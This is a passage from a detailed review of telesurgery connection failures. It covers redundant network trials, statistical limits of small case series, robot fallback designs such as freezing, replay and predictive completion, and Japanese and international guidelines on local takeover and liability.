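Experienced surgeons then performed 16 operations on pigs, removing stomachs, gallbladders, kidneys and sections of rectum. The researchers disconnected one of the lines 92 times and restored it 83 times, making 175 switches. They asked the surgeons to press a foot switch whenever something seemed wrong. The surgeons pressed it 15 times, but never at the moment a line was disconnected or restored.

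In a harder test, four surgeons punctured a pig's renal vein just as the researchers cut one line. The surgeons pressed the bleeding vessel closed after about nine seconds on average, and all four then stitched it successfully.

Morohashi and colleagues think the 15 false alarms came from slight shaking of the robot's arm and from mist on the camera. This is plausible because the surgeons didn't know the robot well. The false alarms also show that a surgeon can mistake another problem for a network fault. If she stops an operation because she thinks the connection is failing, someone still has to find out whether it was.

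The experiment showed protection against losing one line, but the researchers never cut both together, so it provides no evidence about what happens when the link fails completely. One telecommunications company supplied both lines, and a fault in its shared equipment could interrupt both at once. Two lines are much safer if they have separate providers, routes and power supplies.

The type of backup also affects how long an interruption lasts. Hara and colleagues tested a system that, after some simulated failures, took between 5 and 11 seconds to re-establish its encrypted connection. The longest outages in the Virginia experiment lasted three seconds. Sending all the data over two lines at once avoids most of that wait, but the hospital has to pay for both lines all the time.

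### A crushed cable and a loose one

The BMJ trial by Wang and colleagues provides the best clinical evidence on the connection. Each telesurgery used a dedicated line with a backup and spanned a distance of 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres. Mean round-trip network latency ranged from 20.1 milliseconds on the shortest route to 47.5 on the longest. The system lost an average of no more than 1.5 video frames per operation.

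Wang and colleagues counted a telesurgery as successful if the surgeon completed the planned steps without switching to local control or obviously injuring a large vessel or neighbouring organ, and if no system fault postponed the operation. All 32 telesurgeries met these conditions. The remote surgeons also reported less workload than the local surgeons, but they knew which group they were in, and the researchers suspect that this influenced the ratings.

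The researchers had decided beforehand to call telesurgery non-inferior if its success rate was no more than 10 percentage points below that of local surgery. They chose this margin to suit an early stage of the technology, basing it partly on the da Vinci robot's early record. For an established operation, one additional failure in ten would be a lot. The medical teams also judged their own success, although others could check their judgments against video recordings.

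The only failure in the trial occurred in the local group, which didn't depend on a long-distance network. Before anaesthesia, a piece of equipment crushed an external cable. The manufacturer took two days to supply a new one, and the patient had the operation on the third day.

In São Paulo, Artifon and colleagues carried out five telesurgeries in February and March 2026 between two university hospitals about 5 kilometres apart. They used the hospitals' existing wired network, and the console showed a latency of about 12 milliseconds each time. Near the end of the first operation, a prostate removal, a cable beside the patient came loose. The robot stopped receiving the remote surgeon's commands, although the network between the hospitals was working normally. The local surgeon took over and completed the last ten minutes or so without trouble.

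A second line between the hospitals would not have helped, because both lines would have relied on the cable that broke. Artifon and colleagues recommend checking and duplicating this local equipment as carefully as the network. In the fourth operation, the patient's hospital briefly lost power, but a backup supply kept the robot and the connection running.

The cable fault also makes it harder to decide who is responsible for a lost connection. A surgeon at the console may not be able to tell a loose plug beside the patient from a network failure 1,000 kilometres away. A nurse or engineer at the patient's hospital could have secured the plug, but the network company could not. Artifon and colleagues recorded a single latency reading at the end of each operation and kept no continuous log of jitter or packet loss. That was enough to identify a loose cable, but it might not explain a half-second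 freeze just before an injury.

### What 32 operations without a failure can show

If nothing goes wrong in 32 operations, the risk of a failure may still be considerable. Suppose each operation has the same probability *p* of a network failure and the operations are independent. The chance of *n* operations in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

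(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the 32 telesurgeries in the BMJ trial, 3/32 is about 9%. The trial is compatible with a failure rate as high as one operation in 11, although the true rate on those lines was probably much lower. If it was one in 300, there was a 90% chance that all 32 operations would finish without a failure. Showing that failures occur in fewer than one operation in 1,000 would take about 3,000 operations in a row without a failure.

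Wang and colleagues' statistical model gives a narrower range, in which telesurgery's success rate was at worst 3 percentage points below that of local surgery. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and it compares overall success in the two groups rather than estimating how often the network fails.

The Brazilian series is too small to give a useful rate of interruptions. One interruption in five operations is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 0.5% to 72%. The series shows that such a fault can happen during an operation on a patient.

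The pig experiment's 175 switches took place in only 16 operations, with the same equipment, so they weren't independent. The bound from counting them, 3/175 or 1.7%, is therefore less reassuring than it looks. It also applies only to the chance that a surgeon notices the loss of one line while the other is working.

Combining the results of many small series would help if the connections were similar. In the Chinese trial, engineers inspected the dedicated lines before each operation. Thousands of successes on such lines would be weak evidence that surgery would succeed over a connection that a rural hospital shares with the rest of the town.

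Even a reliable failure rate wouldn't show how many patients are harmed, because that also depends on whether a local surgeon can take over. Suppose the link fails completely in one operation in 300, and every failure would injure the patient without a local surgeon. If the local surgeon prevents nine in ten of those injuries, one patient in 3,000 is injured instead of one in 300. A trial of 32 patients would most likely record no injuries at either rate.

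## What the robot does when the signal stops

Sending all the data over two lines, as Morohashi and colleagues did in their pig experiment, makes a complete connection failure less likely but can't rule it out. If the connection fails completely, the remote surgeon can no longer move the instruments, which may be in open space, gripping an artery or halfway through a stitch. The robot then follows fallback behaviour that engineers programmed before the operation, without knowing where the instruments would be when the connection failed.

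### Noticing that commands are missing

The robot's controller can detect that an expected command hasn't arrived, but not whether it is lost or just late. So it starts a timer after each command and changes mode if the timer runs out before the next one arrives.

How far the instrument travels after the signal stops depends on what the commands contain. If each command gives a position or a small step, the instrument stops soon after the commands do. If each gives a speed, the instrument keeps moving for as long as the controller applies the last command. At 10 millimetres per second, it would move 1 millimetre with nobody directing it before a 100-millisecond timer stopped it, and 20 millimetres before a two-second timer did.

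A very short timer would make the robot impossible to operate with on a connection with a lot of jitter, because many commands would arrive late and the robot would stop for each one.

A long timer makes the robot more likely to act on stale commands. In the Virginia simulation, Zhang and colleagues had the robot carry out delayed commands in the order they arrived, so its movements no longer matched the operator's hand. *TEAR* (2026), a paper on remotely controlled robots outside surgery, likewise warns that missing updates can leave a robot acting on old or incomplete commands. Suppose a surgeon starts to pull on some tissue, notices a vessel behind it and moves her hand back, all while the network is delaying her commands. When they arrive, the robot pulls the tissue before it moves back, although she changed her mind before it had moved. A time stamp on each command would let the controller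 discard old ones. But if each command is a small step, discarding some leaves the instrument out of position relative to her hand.

Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, in *Activity-Aware Recovery from Network Communication Loss in Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, a preprint from the University of Virginia, describe a timer that adjusts itself:

*T* = *M* + *c*₁*c*₂*σ*

*M* is the median of the recent gaps between commands, *σ* is their standard deviation, and *c*₁ is a constant tuned to recent traffic. The factor *c*₂ shrinks when the last command was for a large movement, so the timer runs out sooner when a missing command would take the instrument further off course.

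Researchers compared four timers on recordings of people moving pegs with a da Vinci robot. The simulated network lost a quarter of the commands and added an average delay of 50 milliseconds. Whenever a timer ran out, software filled in with predicted movements, and they measured how far the instrument strayed from the recorded path.

| Timer based on | False alarm rate | Missed loss rate | Detection delay | Deviation from the path |
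|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0% | 33% | 131 ms | 12.3 mm |
| Median gap | 27% | 2% | 85 ms | 8.1 mm |
| Median gap plus one standard deviation | 0.2% | 26% | 115 ms | 9.2 mm |
| Median gap plus the adjustable margin | 0.8% | 19% | 94 ms | 3.6 mm |

A loss counts as missed here even if the timer would catch it a moment later. The adjustable timer wasn't the best at detection by any of the three measures, but it kept the instrument closest to its path. Roodabeh and Alemzadeh attribute this to its catching the loss of large movements. Their abstract makes the improvement look bigger than it was, because it compares the 3.6 millimetres with nearly 26 millimetres without any recovery, and the 26 comes from a simulation that lost half the commands.

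A false alarm matters little if the software fills in a tenth of a second of movement, but a lot if the robot stops until somebody resets it. Roodabeh and Alemzadeh therefore set a second limit, which lets the software fill in for up to two seconds before the robot treats the connection as lost.

The monitor counts arriving commands, so it would not detect a freeze that affected only the surgeon's video. The console would have to detect the freeze and send the robot a warning over a connection that may itself be failing. A safer design would have the console keep confirming that the video is arriving, and have the robot treat a missing confirmation as a link loss.

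Hospitals can also plan to act before the signal stops. Thoracic surgeons in São Paulo agreed in advance to switch to local control if latency went above 200 milliseconds, according to *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program*. Latency stayed well below that in both operations, so they never had to apply the rule.

### Holding still

Telesurgical robots typically halt when they lose communication, as Zhang and colleagues note. The dental robot in *Haptic bilateral teleoperation system for free-hand dental procedures* (2025) does this simply by continuing to track the last valid target position when no new one arrives.

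The developer decided that the robot should freeze when the signal stops, though holding still can look like the absence of a decision. The surgeon chose the instrument's position, but only as a point to pass through. She had live video until the connection failed, but she was using it to plan a movement and had no reason to ask whether that point would be a good place to stop.

Suppose the signal stops while the surgeon is pulling the gallbladder upwards to expose its ducts, and the robot holds still. The ventilator keeps moving the patient's diaphragm, and the liver moves with it. A surgeon in control would ease off when the tissue began to stretch too far, but the gripper stays where it is, and the tissue may tear. A clamp on an artery may be harmless for ten seconds but starve an organ of blood if it stays there much longer. An electric cutter that holds still with the current on will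 keep burning tissue, so the fallback has to switch off the power as well as stop the arm.

The dental robot's arm is compliant, meaning it gives way when pushed. Its controller limits the force it applies, and a separate emergency stop monitors the contact forces. These measures would help with stretched tissue, but an instrument that gives way is poorly suited to pressing on a bleeding vessel. The right stiffness depends on what the instrument was doing when the signal stopped, which a simple "hold the last position" rule doesn't take into account.

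A surgeon who knows that the robot will freeze if the signal stops can reduce the risk of injury by pulling more gently and not leaving a needle halfway through a vessel longer than necessary. If she ignores these precautions and tissue tears, she shares responsibility. But she can't operate without putting some tension on tissue, so some risk remains however careful she is.

### Withdrawing the instruments

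If a stationary instrument can injure the patient, the robot could instead move it away, either by backing it out along the path it came in or by lifting the tip a few centimetres clear of the tissue. None of the research prototypes from Johns Hopkins, Virginia and Munich discussed here does this.

An engineer would have chosen the movement months earlier, knowing the robot's geometry but nothing about this patient. Withdrawal makes sense for a camera or a closed instrument in open space, but it is dangerous for a gripper that is holding something. If the jaws stay shut, the robot pulls the tissue with it. If they open first, they may release a vessel the surgeon was pinching to stop bleeding. The path may also have changed since the instrument came in, for example if a loop of bowel has slid into it.

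The software could use the camera or the forces on the arm to check whether an instrument is touching tissue before withdrawing it. But the software would then be judging the state of the tissue, and if it were wrong, the instrument would move when the remote surgeon couldn't stop it. Holding still lets the local surgeon find the instruments where the remote surgeon left them.

### Replaying what the surgeon did in the meantime

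Wang, Barragan and colleagues (2024) at Johns Hopkins University tried to let the surgeon keep working through short outages. *A Digital Twin for Telesurgery under Intermittent Communication* describes the digital twin they built, a simulation that mirrors the real robot and its surroundings. They used a da Vinci with research electronics and recorded the positions of objects by touching them with the tip of its instrument, so that the simulation would line up with the camera's picture.

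While the connection works, the operator's commands go to both the real robot and a simulated one. When it fails, the real robot stays still and the operator's picture freezes. The console then draws the simulated instrument over the frozen picture. The operator keeps working with this instrument, and a computer stores her movements. When the connection returns, the real robot repeats them at double speed by skipping every other stored position. The computer adds new movements to the end of the queue until the robot has caught up.

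Eight engineering students tested this by moving three pegs across a board and back with one hand. The connection worked for an average of 3.2 seconds at a time and then failed for an average of 0.8 seconds. Each student did the task with replay and in a baseline version, in which the handles locked and the robot waited for the connection to return.

The mean time fell from 178.6 seconds in the baseline to 137.0 with replay, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.005). One student went from 140 seconds to 75, while two others saved only 3 and 7 seconds. Average workload scores were lower with replay on every part of the questionnaire, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

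The connection was down for a fifth of the time, so using all of that time should save about 20%. The average saving was slightly higher, at 23%. Wang, Barragan and colleagues suggest that locking the handles interrupted the students' movements, and that they needed a moment to resume. That is plausible, but individual savings ranged from 2% to 46%, so a group of eight is too small to show that the true average is above 20%.

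Part of the system didn't work in the test. While the robot was catching up, the console could not display the simulated instrument and the computer could not add new movements to the queue, so the robot replayed only what the students had done during the outage. The researchers expect the complete system to do better, and it might, but the missing part is the hardest for an operator, who has to make new movements while watching the robot carry out old ones. The experiment didn't test how well people manage that.

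The task also suited the simulation. The board didn't move, and the pegs were shaped to encourage the students to grasp them in the same place each time. The software treated a peg as caught if the gripper closed near it. If the real gripper had missed, the student would have gone on moving a peg on the screen that the real gripper wasn't holding.

### How long catching up takes

Suppose the connection is down for *T* seconds and the robot replays the stored movements at *r* times their original speed. When the connection returns, the queue holds *T* seconds of movement. In each second after that, the robot gets through *r* seconds of movement and the surgeon adds one more. After *t* seconds, the queue holds

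*T* + *t* − *rt* = *T* − (*r* − 1)*t*

and it is empty when

*t* = *T*/(*r* − 1)

At double speed, the robot takes as long to catch up as the outage lasted. After a ten-second outage, it needs another ten seconds, during which it performs twenty seconds of movement.

If a surgeon sees bleeding as soon as the picture comes back, her response also goes to the end of the queue, behind *T* seconds of older movements. It reaches the tissue *T*/*r* seconds later.

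| Outage | Replay speed | Time to catch up | Wait for a movement made as the connection returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 2× | 1 s | 0.5 s |
| 10 s | 2× | 10 s | 5 s |
| 10 s | 3× | 5 s | 3.3 s |

Five seconds is a long wait when an artery is bleeding, so the surgeon needs a way to cancel the queued movements, and the robot needs to put that command ahead of everything else. Faster replay shortens the wait but makes the movements harder to stop in time. At triple speed, an instrument that the surgeon moved towards a vessel at a careful 4 millimetres per second would approach it at 12.

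Frequent outages make it harder for the robot to catch up, because the queue grows during outages and shrinks only between them. If the connection is down for a fraction *f* of the time, the robot keeps up only if *f* is less than (*r* − 1)/*r*, which is one half at double speed. In the worst outages that Zhang and colleagues simulated, the connection was down about half the time, so a robot replaying at double speed would have struggled to catch up. Wang, Barragan and colleagues designed their method for short outages and scenes that barely move, and say that other conditions may need a different approach.

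### Whose movements are they?

Wang, Barragan and colleagues claim that during replay the instrument does only what the surgeon meant it to do, and "never performs an autonomous selection of actions". In the IEC's terms, the surgeon generates and selects the movements and the robot only executes them. The claim is nearly true in those terms. The software changes the speed and leaves out half the stored positions, but it doesn't add a new destination for the instrument.

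The claim is much less reassuring about blame. Suppose the picture freezes while a surgeon is about to cut a strand of tissue beside the bile duct. She moves the simulated scissors to the strand and closes them. Meanwhile the patient's liver shifts by half a centimetre, and when the connection returns, the real scissors close on the duct. She alone chose and commanded the cut, but she relied on a simulation that showed the duct somewhere else, so she didn't know what she was cutting.

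The overlay showed her that the connection was down, so it is fair to ask whether she should have known. Relying on a two-second-old picture may be reasonable when moving an instrument through open space but careless when cutting beside a duct. If the hospital had told her that replay was safe for cutting, much of the blame would shift to the hospital and to whoever had given it that assurance.

The researchers recognise the danger from changes in the scene. They propose that a later version should work out what the user intended during the outage and adapt the stored movements to the real surroundings, especially near high-risk areas. This would make the bile duct injury less likely, but the software would then be choosing some of the movements. A replay system for living tissue can't guarantee that every movement is the surgeon's own if it also corrects the ones that no longer fit.

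### Continuing a predicted movement

Software can also try to supply the commands the surgeon would have sent. In *Semi-autonomous assistance for telesurgery under communication loss*, Ishida and colleagues (2023) tested early ways of recovering from outages, using only simulation. According to Zhang and colleagues, the outages were random and lasted up to three seconds. The work included a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating how an instrument is moving and projecting that movement forward.

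This kind of projection works while the hand keeps moving in the same direction but fails when the hand turns. Roodabeh and Alemzadeh used an improved version of the filter for comparison and found that the filter could not predict when people would raise or lower a peg. Their system uses a neural network trained on recordings of the task. It uses the last second of instrument movement and video to recognise the current action, such as grasping a peg, and predict what comes next.

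With half the commands missing and no attempt to recover them, the instrument strayed by up to nearly 26 millimetres. The filter left errors of 6 to 11.7 millimetres in the hardest movements, and the neural network kept every error below 4.5 millimetres. An error close to 4.5 millimetres would still be large near an artery. The errors also measure only how closely the software imitated one person's recorded movement on a pegboard, which is only loosely related to whether a movement would be safe in a patient.

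When the robot continues a predicted movement, the surgeon has chosen only the beginning. The rest comes from software trained on other people's demonstrations, by engineers who knew the task in general but nothing about this moment. The software runs beside the patient and still receives the live picture during the outage, so it has newer information than a surgeon using replay, but it can't be held responsible for how it uses that information.

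Predictions of the surgeon's next movement are least reliable when she was about to do something unusual. Suppose she is pulling tissue aside, and a small tear appears just as the connection fails. She would stop, but a model trained on hundreds of smooth pulls may predict that she will continue, and a robot acting on that prediction could turn the small tear into a large one.

### Finishing the step without the surgeon

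If the connection is still down after two seconds, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh's software stops imitating the surgeon and completes the task it has inferred she had begun. It identifies the remaining actions and generates a path for each, using formulas fitted to earlier demonstrations. The goal is a safe state, which the researchers define as every peg resting on its own pole, with the instruments in view and touching nothing. The robot then goes into an emergency stop until the surgeon resets it.

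The average durations of the actions in one peg transfer add up to about 22 seconds. If the connection fails at the very beginning, the robot may have to work for around 20 seconds without the surgeon. The rest of the transfer is then delegated to the robot, though the surgeon did not choose to delegate it at that moment.

The researchers simulated complete failures at random points in recorded transfers, 30 times for each kind of action. The average deviation from the recorded path was between 1 and 4.2 millimetres, depending on the action and the robot. They matched corresponding points on the two paths before calculating the deviation, so a movement in the right place at the wrong time could still score well. The test used only recordings, with nobody at the console and no robot moving.

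"Safe" is also easy to define on a pegboard. The researchers acknowledge that the task follows a single fixed order and has none of the complexity of soft tissue. In surgery, the safer response can depend on the step. If the signal stops while a surgeon is closing a clip on the cystic duct, finishing the last half-second of the movement is probably safer than stopping. If she has sewn half of a bowel join, the robot would need several minutes to finish, and a local surgeon could probably reach the instruments sooner.

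In *Prompt2Auto*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could take over a real robot arm from a remote operator, though the task was drawing on a whiteboard. An operator at a remote console in Munich first drew a treble clef, and the software learned the shape from that one example. The operator began a second clef, and the researchers cut the network partway through. The software predicted the rest of the curve, allowing for differences in size and angle between the two clefs, and the arm finished the drawing. The researchers call this a simplified version of telesurgery.

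The operator had chosen the shape and drawn the beginning, so the software could predict fairly well where the line should go. A surgeon dissecting around an artery has no finished example of this patient's anatomy to copy. The software also compares the start of a movement with every skill it has learned and continues with the closest match. Yang, Dai and colleagues accept that a very short start may be ambiguous. A wrong match on a whiteboard would produce the wrong symbol, but in an operation the robot might continue a cut when the surgeon had meant to push the tissue aside.

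The rule for stopping would also need to change before the software could be used in surgery. In the published version, the software stops predicting only if it is uncertain and the position also meets a test based on where the demonstration ended. The researchers suggest that practical versions should use the level of uncertainty to determine whether the robot may act. They expect difficulty with tasks that involve a lot of contact, as most surgery does.

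*ASAP* (Gonzalez, Balakuntala and colleagues, 2023) gives the surgeon a larger part in the decision. She performs one piece of the task at a time in a simulator, which responds immediately however bad the connection is. Software recognises what she is trying to do and sends an instruction to the robot, which carries out the action by itself. The FORwARD project's *Remote Semi-autonomous Tele-surgery* uses the same approach and describes it as a way to cope with delays.

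The system tolerated delays of up to five seconds. Its performance rate was 87% when moving pegs under fluid that imitated bleeding, and 88% in debridement, the removal of damaged tissue. Under delay, it cut completion time by 45% for the pegs and 11% for debridement. If the performance rate is the share of successful attempts, roughly one in eight failed, which would be far too many in a patient.

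With ASAP, the surgeon chooses the action and the software generates the robot's movements. Unlike simple replay, this lets the robot adjust if the tissue has shifted since she last saw it. But the software can misidentify the action she intended. If she pushes a simulated vessel aside and the robot grasps the real one, she didn't choose that action, even though it resulted from something she did.

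### When the connection returns

When the connection returns after the robot has acted alone, the surgeon sees a picture that no longer matches the one she remembers. Jacobsen, Wester and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Cognition for AI-supported Remote Operations*, discuss the same difficulty in seaports, where software might have to direct ships while human supervisors are cut off. They object to systems that simply halt or follow a fixed plan, because ships keep arriving and the weather may get worse. They want software that can take over temporarily and then explain what it did, how certain it was and where it lacked information.

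A bleeding patient, like the ships, can't wait for the signal to return, so their objection to passive systems also applies to surgery. But they describe the software as temporarily assuming responsibility, when it can assume only control. A person still has to answer for a stitch the robot finished during an outage, and the remote surgeon needs to know the stitch is finished before she pulls on the thread. The emergency stop in Roodabeh and Alemzadeh's design at least gives her time to look before she moves anything.

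None of these recovery systems was tested on patients. Ishida and colleagues worked in simulation, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh used recordings, and the others used pegs, debridement exercises or a whiteboard. The *Expert Consensus‐Based Technical Guidelines for Remote Robotic‐Assisted Surgery and Procedures*, whose authors include employees of Intuitive and Medtronic, exclude situations in which a robot operates autonomously without input from a remote operator. They therefore seem not to cover software that finishes a step during link loss. In the BMJ trial, Wang and colleagues planned for a local surgeon to take control from the back-up console and complete the remaining steps.

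## Who takes over beside the patient

If the link to the remote surgeon is lost, somebody in the operating room has to finish the operation or at least leave the patient safe, whatever the robot's fallback behaviour. Two groups have published recommendations on who should do this and what that person needs. Mori, Hirano and colleagues wrote *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery, 2nd Edition* (2026) for the Japan Surgical Society. *Clinical Recommendations for Remote Robotic Assisted Surgery* (Fong, Raptis and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of an international conference held by the Clinical Robotic Surgery Association. Employees of robot makers helped to write both documents.

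### Noticing, deciding and switching control

Suppose a remote surgeon is removing a gallbladder when the connection fails. One of her instruments is pulling the gallbladder upwards, and another, an electric hook, is next to the artery that supplies it.

The people in the room first have to notice the failure. They usually still have a live picture from the endoscope, but it shows only that the instruments have stopped, which also happens whenever a surgeon pauses to think. Fong and colleagues therefore want the robot to alert both teams when the network changes. So that the teams can still talk, Mori and colleagues require the voice and video connection between the two rooms to use a separate line from the robot's, with mobile phones or something similar for emergencies. They also require an engineer at each site who knows the robot. The engineers need to find out quickly whether the network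 or the robot has failed, because a local surgeon can keep using the robot if only the network is down.

Mori and colleagues leave the decision to stop remote control to the local surgeon or local staff, who must act promptly if the operation can't continue properly or safely. Both sites prepare an emergency manual beforehand, with criteria for suspending telesurgery and for changing to laparoscopic or open surgery. The local team should decide because it can see the patient and intervene. But if the picture freezes for two seconds and nothing is bleeding, changing surgeons halfway through a step may be riskier than waiting.

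The local surgeon may also hesitate to overrule the remote surgeon, who in Japan must be a certified instructor. A numerical limit lets the local surgeon stop the telesurgery without criticising the remote surgeon's work. Besides their latency limit, the thoracic surgeons in São Paulo had agreed to switch to local control after any technical or surgical event during the operation, or any problem at the local console. An engineer can read latency off a screen, but a surgical event could include a little bleeding, so somebody would have had to judge whether to switch. Nothing triggered these rules in the programme's two operations, and the surgeons acknowledge in *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* that they don't know how well or how quickly the rules would work on a failing network.

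The local surgeon then needs operating authority, the right to command the instruments. The robot enforces this right. Mori and colleagues require a console that can switch authority between the two surgeons and record each change. In a planned handover, the surgeons can agree to switch. AdventHealth, an American hospital group, describes operations on pigs in 2024 in which surgeons in Orlando and Shanghai took turns controlling one robot. If the link fails, the remote surgeon can't hand over authority from her console, so the local surgeon must be able to take it without her. When the connection returns, the robot must ignore her console and discard any stored movements, or the instruments could start following her hands while he is using them.

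### Making the instruments safe and finishing

The local surgeon now has to deal with each instrument where it stopped. In the gallbladder example, he would switch off the power to the hook, move it away from the artery and then ease the pull on the gallbladder. If a gripper is holding a bleeding vessel shut, he should leave it there until he has another way to stop the bleeding. He needs a live picture and an assistant who knows how to release the instruments by hand.

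Unless whoever takes over continues with the robot, the team also has to undock it by detaching its arms from the patient and moving them out of the way. Hospitals can't assume the bedside assistant has practised this. *Consensus guidelines on the bedside assistant skills required in robotic surgery* (Brian, Murillo and colleagues, 2024) describes large differences in assistants' training. Fong and colleagues want everyone, including the remote surgeon, to rehearse emergency undocking, conversion for bleeding and communication failure before a programme begins, and to repeat standardised training periodically.

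There are three ways to continue:

| Method | When it is suitable | Skill needed | Equipment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the robot | The network has failed, but the robot works. | Operating this model of robot | A second console at the patient's hospital |
| Laparoscopy, which is keyhole surgery with hand-held instruments | The robot has failed, and any bleeding is under control. | Doing the operation without a robot | A camera and laparoscopic instruments |
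| Open surgery | Bleeding is heavy, or keyhole surgery no longer works. | Opening the body quickly and controlling bleeding | Instruments for that part of the body, clamps and sutures for blood vessels, products that stop bleeding, and blood for transfusion |

Continuing with the robot changes the least, since the ports and instruments are already in place. The São Paulo thoracic team had a second console at the patient's hospital for this purpose. But a hospital can't rely on the robot alone. Mori and colleagues require it to have the staff and equipment needed to finish the operation without the robot. Fong and colleagues also want smaller hospitals to have a plan for transferring patients to a larger one.

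How quickly the local surgeon can take over depends on where he is. For operations with a high risk of emergency conversion, Fong and colleagues want him in the operating room during the critical parts. For other operations, they want him only to be on site and available. If a vessel bleeds at 100 millilitres a minute and he needs five minutes to arrive and get ready, the patient loses half a litre, about a tenth of an adult's blood. At 300 millilitres a minute, the loss is 1.5 litres, which can be life-threatening. A rare severe bleed during a low-risk operation would therefore get the slowest response. That may be a reasonable use of surgeons' time, but only if someone beside the patient can control the bleeding until the surgeon arrives.

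### Who is responsible under the Japanese guidelines

Mori and colleagues divide telesurgery into three types. In one, telementoring, a remote expert advises by voice and by drawing on the local surgeon's screen but doesn't move the instruments.

| | Telementoring | Telesurgical support | Full telesurgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the instruments | Local surgeon | Local and remote surgeons, by switching operating authority | Remote surgeon |
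| Who has primary responsibility | Local surgeon | Local surgeon | Remote surgeon |
| Must the parties settle beforehand how to share liability? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who responds to an emergency | Local surgeon | Local surgeon | Local staff who are not surgeons |
| Possible in Japan now | Yes | Yes | No |

In telesurgical support, the local surgeon and the head of the local hospital are in principle responsible for the outcome, including complications after the operation. Before each case, they must discuss with the remote surgeon and the head of the remote hospital whether and how far to share that responsibility, and put the result in writing. How much weight a court would give the agreement is a separate legal question.

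The default fits the local surgeon's usual role as the patient's attending doctor, while the remote surgeon may have had no earlier part in the patient's care. But the default is only a starting point, so a lot depends on the written agreement. An agreement to split responsibility equally would be little help after an injury. It would be more useful to specify who performs each step, who can stop the telesurgery and who will explain a complication to the patient.

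### How other surgical societies divide responsibility

Fong and colleagues recommend that all members of the team share liability for harm. Only 76% of the expert panel voted for this, the lowest figure for any of the 21 recommendations and below the conference's 80% threshold for acceptance. A separate jury of ten people without expertise in remote surgery approved it unanimously. The experts had good reason to hesitate, because the team includes the nurses and the anaesthetist. Read literally, the recommendation would make a nurse who did everything right share liability for a duct that the remote surgeon cut.

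The more useful second part of the same recommendation is that the remote surgeon's liability may depend on her role in directing the operation, even when she isn't controlling the instruments. If she tells the local surgeon where to cut and he follows her advice, she can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that he had the controls.

The Society of Robotic Surgery published two sets of recommendations in 2025, both summarised in *A proposed ethical framework for informed consent in elective robotic telesurgery* (Frenkel, Moschovas and colleagues, 2026). In the earlier set, the society asks the surgical teams, hospitals, robot manufacturer and telecommunications provider to define how they share responsibility and liability. In the later set, it asks for a named local surgeon who will assume responsibility if telesurgery fails or stops.

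Naming the local surgeon who takes over places responsibility on the person in control, which is closer to the usual conditions for fair blame than making the whole team liable. But it doesn't settle every case. If the remote surgeon had already torn a vessel when the connection failed, the local surgeon is responsible for how he treats the tear but not for causing it. A record of who had operating authority would show when control changed hands, but the tear might not become visible until a minute later, so the record alone might not show who caused it.

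### Can the remote surgeon keep full responsibility?

Peter Angelos, a surgeon who directs a centre for clinical medical ethics at the University of Chicago, told the writer Stacey Kusterbeck that the remote surgeon must take full responsibility for the operation and for what happens to the patient, regardless of distance.

Angelos and the Japanese committee partly have different operations in mind. Angelos describes a surgeon who operates on a patient from far away. Mori and colleagues mostly expect the remote surgeon to assist, or to do part of the operation while a local surgeon remains the primary operator. But they also allow the remote surgeon to take the lead when necessary, and in those cases the two positions conflict.

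Suppose the connection is working perfectly and the remote surgeon cuts the common bile duct by mistake. The local surgeon was watching the same picture and could have spoken up, but he had no more time to react than a surgeon supervising an autonomous robot. Unless a written agreement changes the default, he and his hospital are responsible for an injury she caused. That could make him a moral crumple zone. He also has to negotiate the agreement with someone whose help he needs, which makes it harder to ask her to accept more of the blame.

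The Japanese rule works better for deciding who must face the patient than for deciding who is to blame. The local surgeon will be there the next morning to treat the complication and explain what happened, so the patient doesn't have to track down a surgeon in another city. But the local surgeon isn't to blame for the remote surgeon's mistake just because he faces the patient, and she still owes an explanation for it.

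Angelos's rule is harder to apply after the link is lost. If the local surgeon takes over and injures the bowel, the remote surgeon didn't choose that movement and couldn't prevent it. She is still responsible for agreeing to operate with this backup arrangement, and for any damage she had already done. If she knew he had never handled serious bleeding, her responsibility could be considerable. But if the arrangement was sound and he was careless, it would be unfair to blame her for his mistake.

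One surgeon's responsibility doesn't have to shrink because the other is also responsible. If the remote surgeon cuts the wrong duct, and the surgeon beside the patient notices in time to stop her but says nothing, she can be fully to blame for the cut and he can be to blame for keeping quiet. Splitting responsibility into percentages may be useful for dividing compensation, but it doesn't describe this situation well.

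### When the rescuer has less experience

A hospital often asks for a remote surgeon because its own surgeons are less experienced in the operation. Douglas Hanto, who co-chairs a working group on surgical ethics at Harvard Medical School, told Kusterbeck that the team beside a telesurgery patient can't perform the procedure on its own. Patients may wonder whether they are in the best hands if that team has to take over.

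Under the Japanese guidelines, a team that couldn't finish the operation would not qualify for telesurgical support. But Mori and colleagues set a modest minimum for experience. The local surgeon must be certified in their specialty and in robotic surgery, and must have received direct instruction in the planned procedure from a certified instructor at least once. The hospital must also have done the robotic procedure at least once. Specialist societies can set stricter requirements, and they probably should for difficult operations, because doing a procedure once with an instructor's help is weak evidence that a surgeon can finish it alone in an emergency.

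The timing of a failure could make this worse. The remote surgeon is likely to take the controls for the hardest steps, since the hospital wanted her for those. If the connection fails while she is operating, the local surgeon has to take over a step he may be least prepared to do.

Fong and colleagues ask for a local surgeon who can either perform the procedure or control bleeding, which are very different abilities. A general surgeon who has never removed a prostate might still be able to open the abdomen, stop the bleeding and keep the patient alive, but the patient might then need another operation elsewhere. This arrangement is safer than full telesurgery, but it doesn't qualify as telesurgical support, which requires a local team that can finish the operation.

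Requiring a local surgeon who can finish the operation protects patients, but it excludes the hospitals that most need outside help. A weaker backup standard would allow telesurgery in more hospitals. Fong and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence behind their own requirement as low, so the choice between the two standards depends mostly on judgement. The weaker backup is hard to justify for a planned operation on a patient who could travel.

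### Who stood by in Gibraltar and Florida

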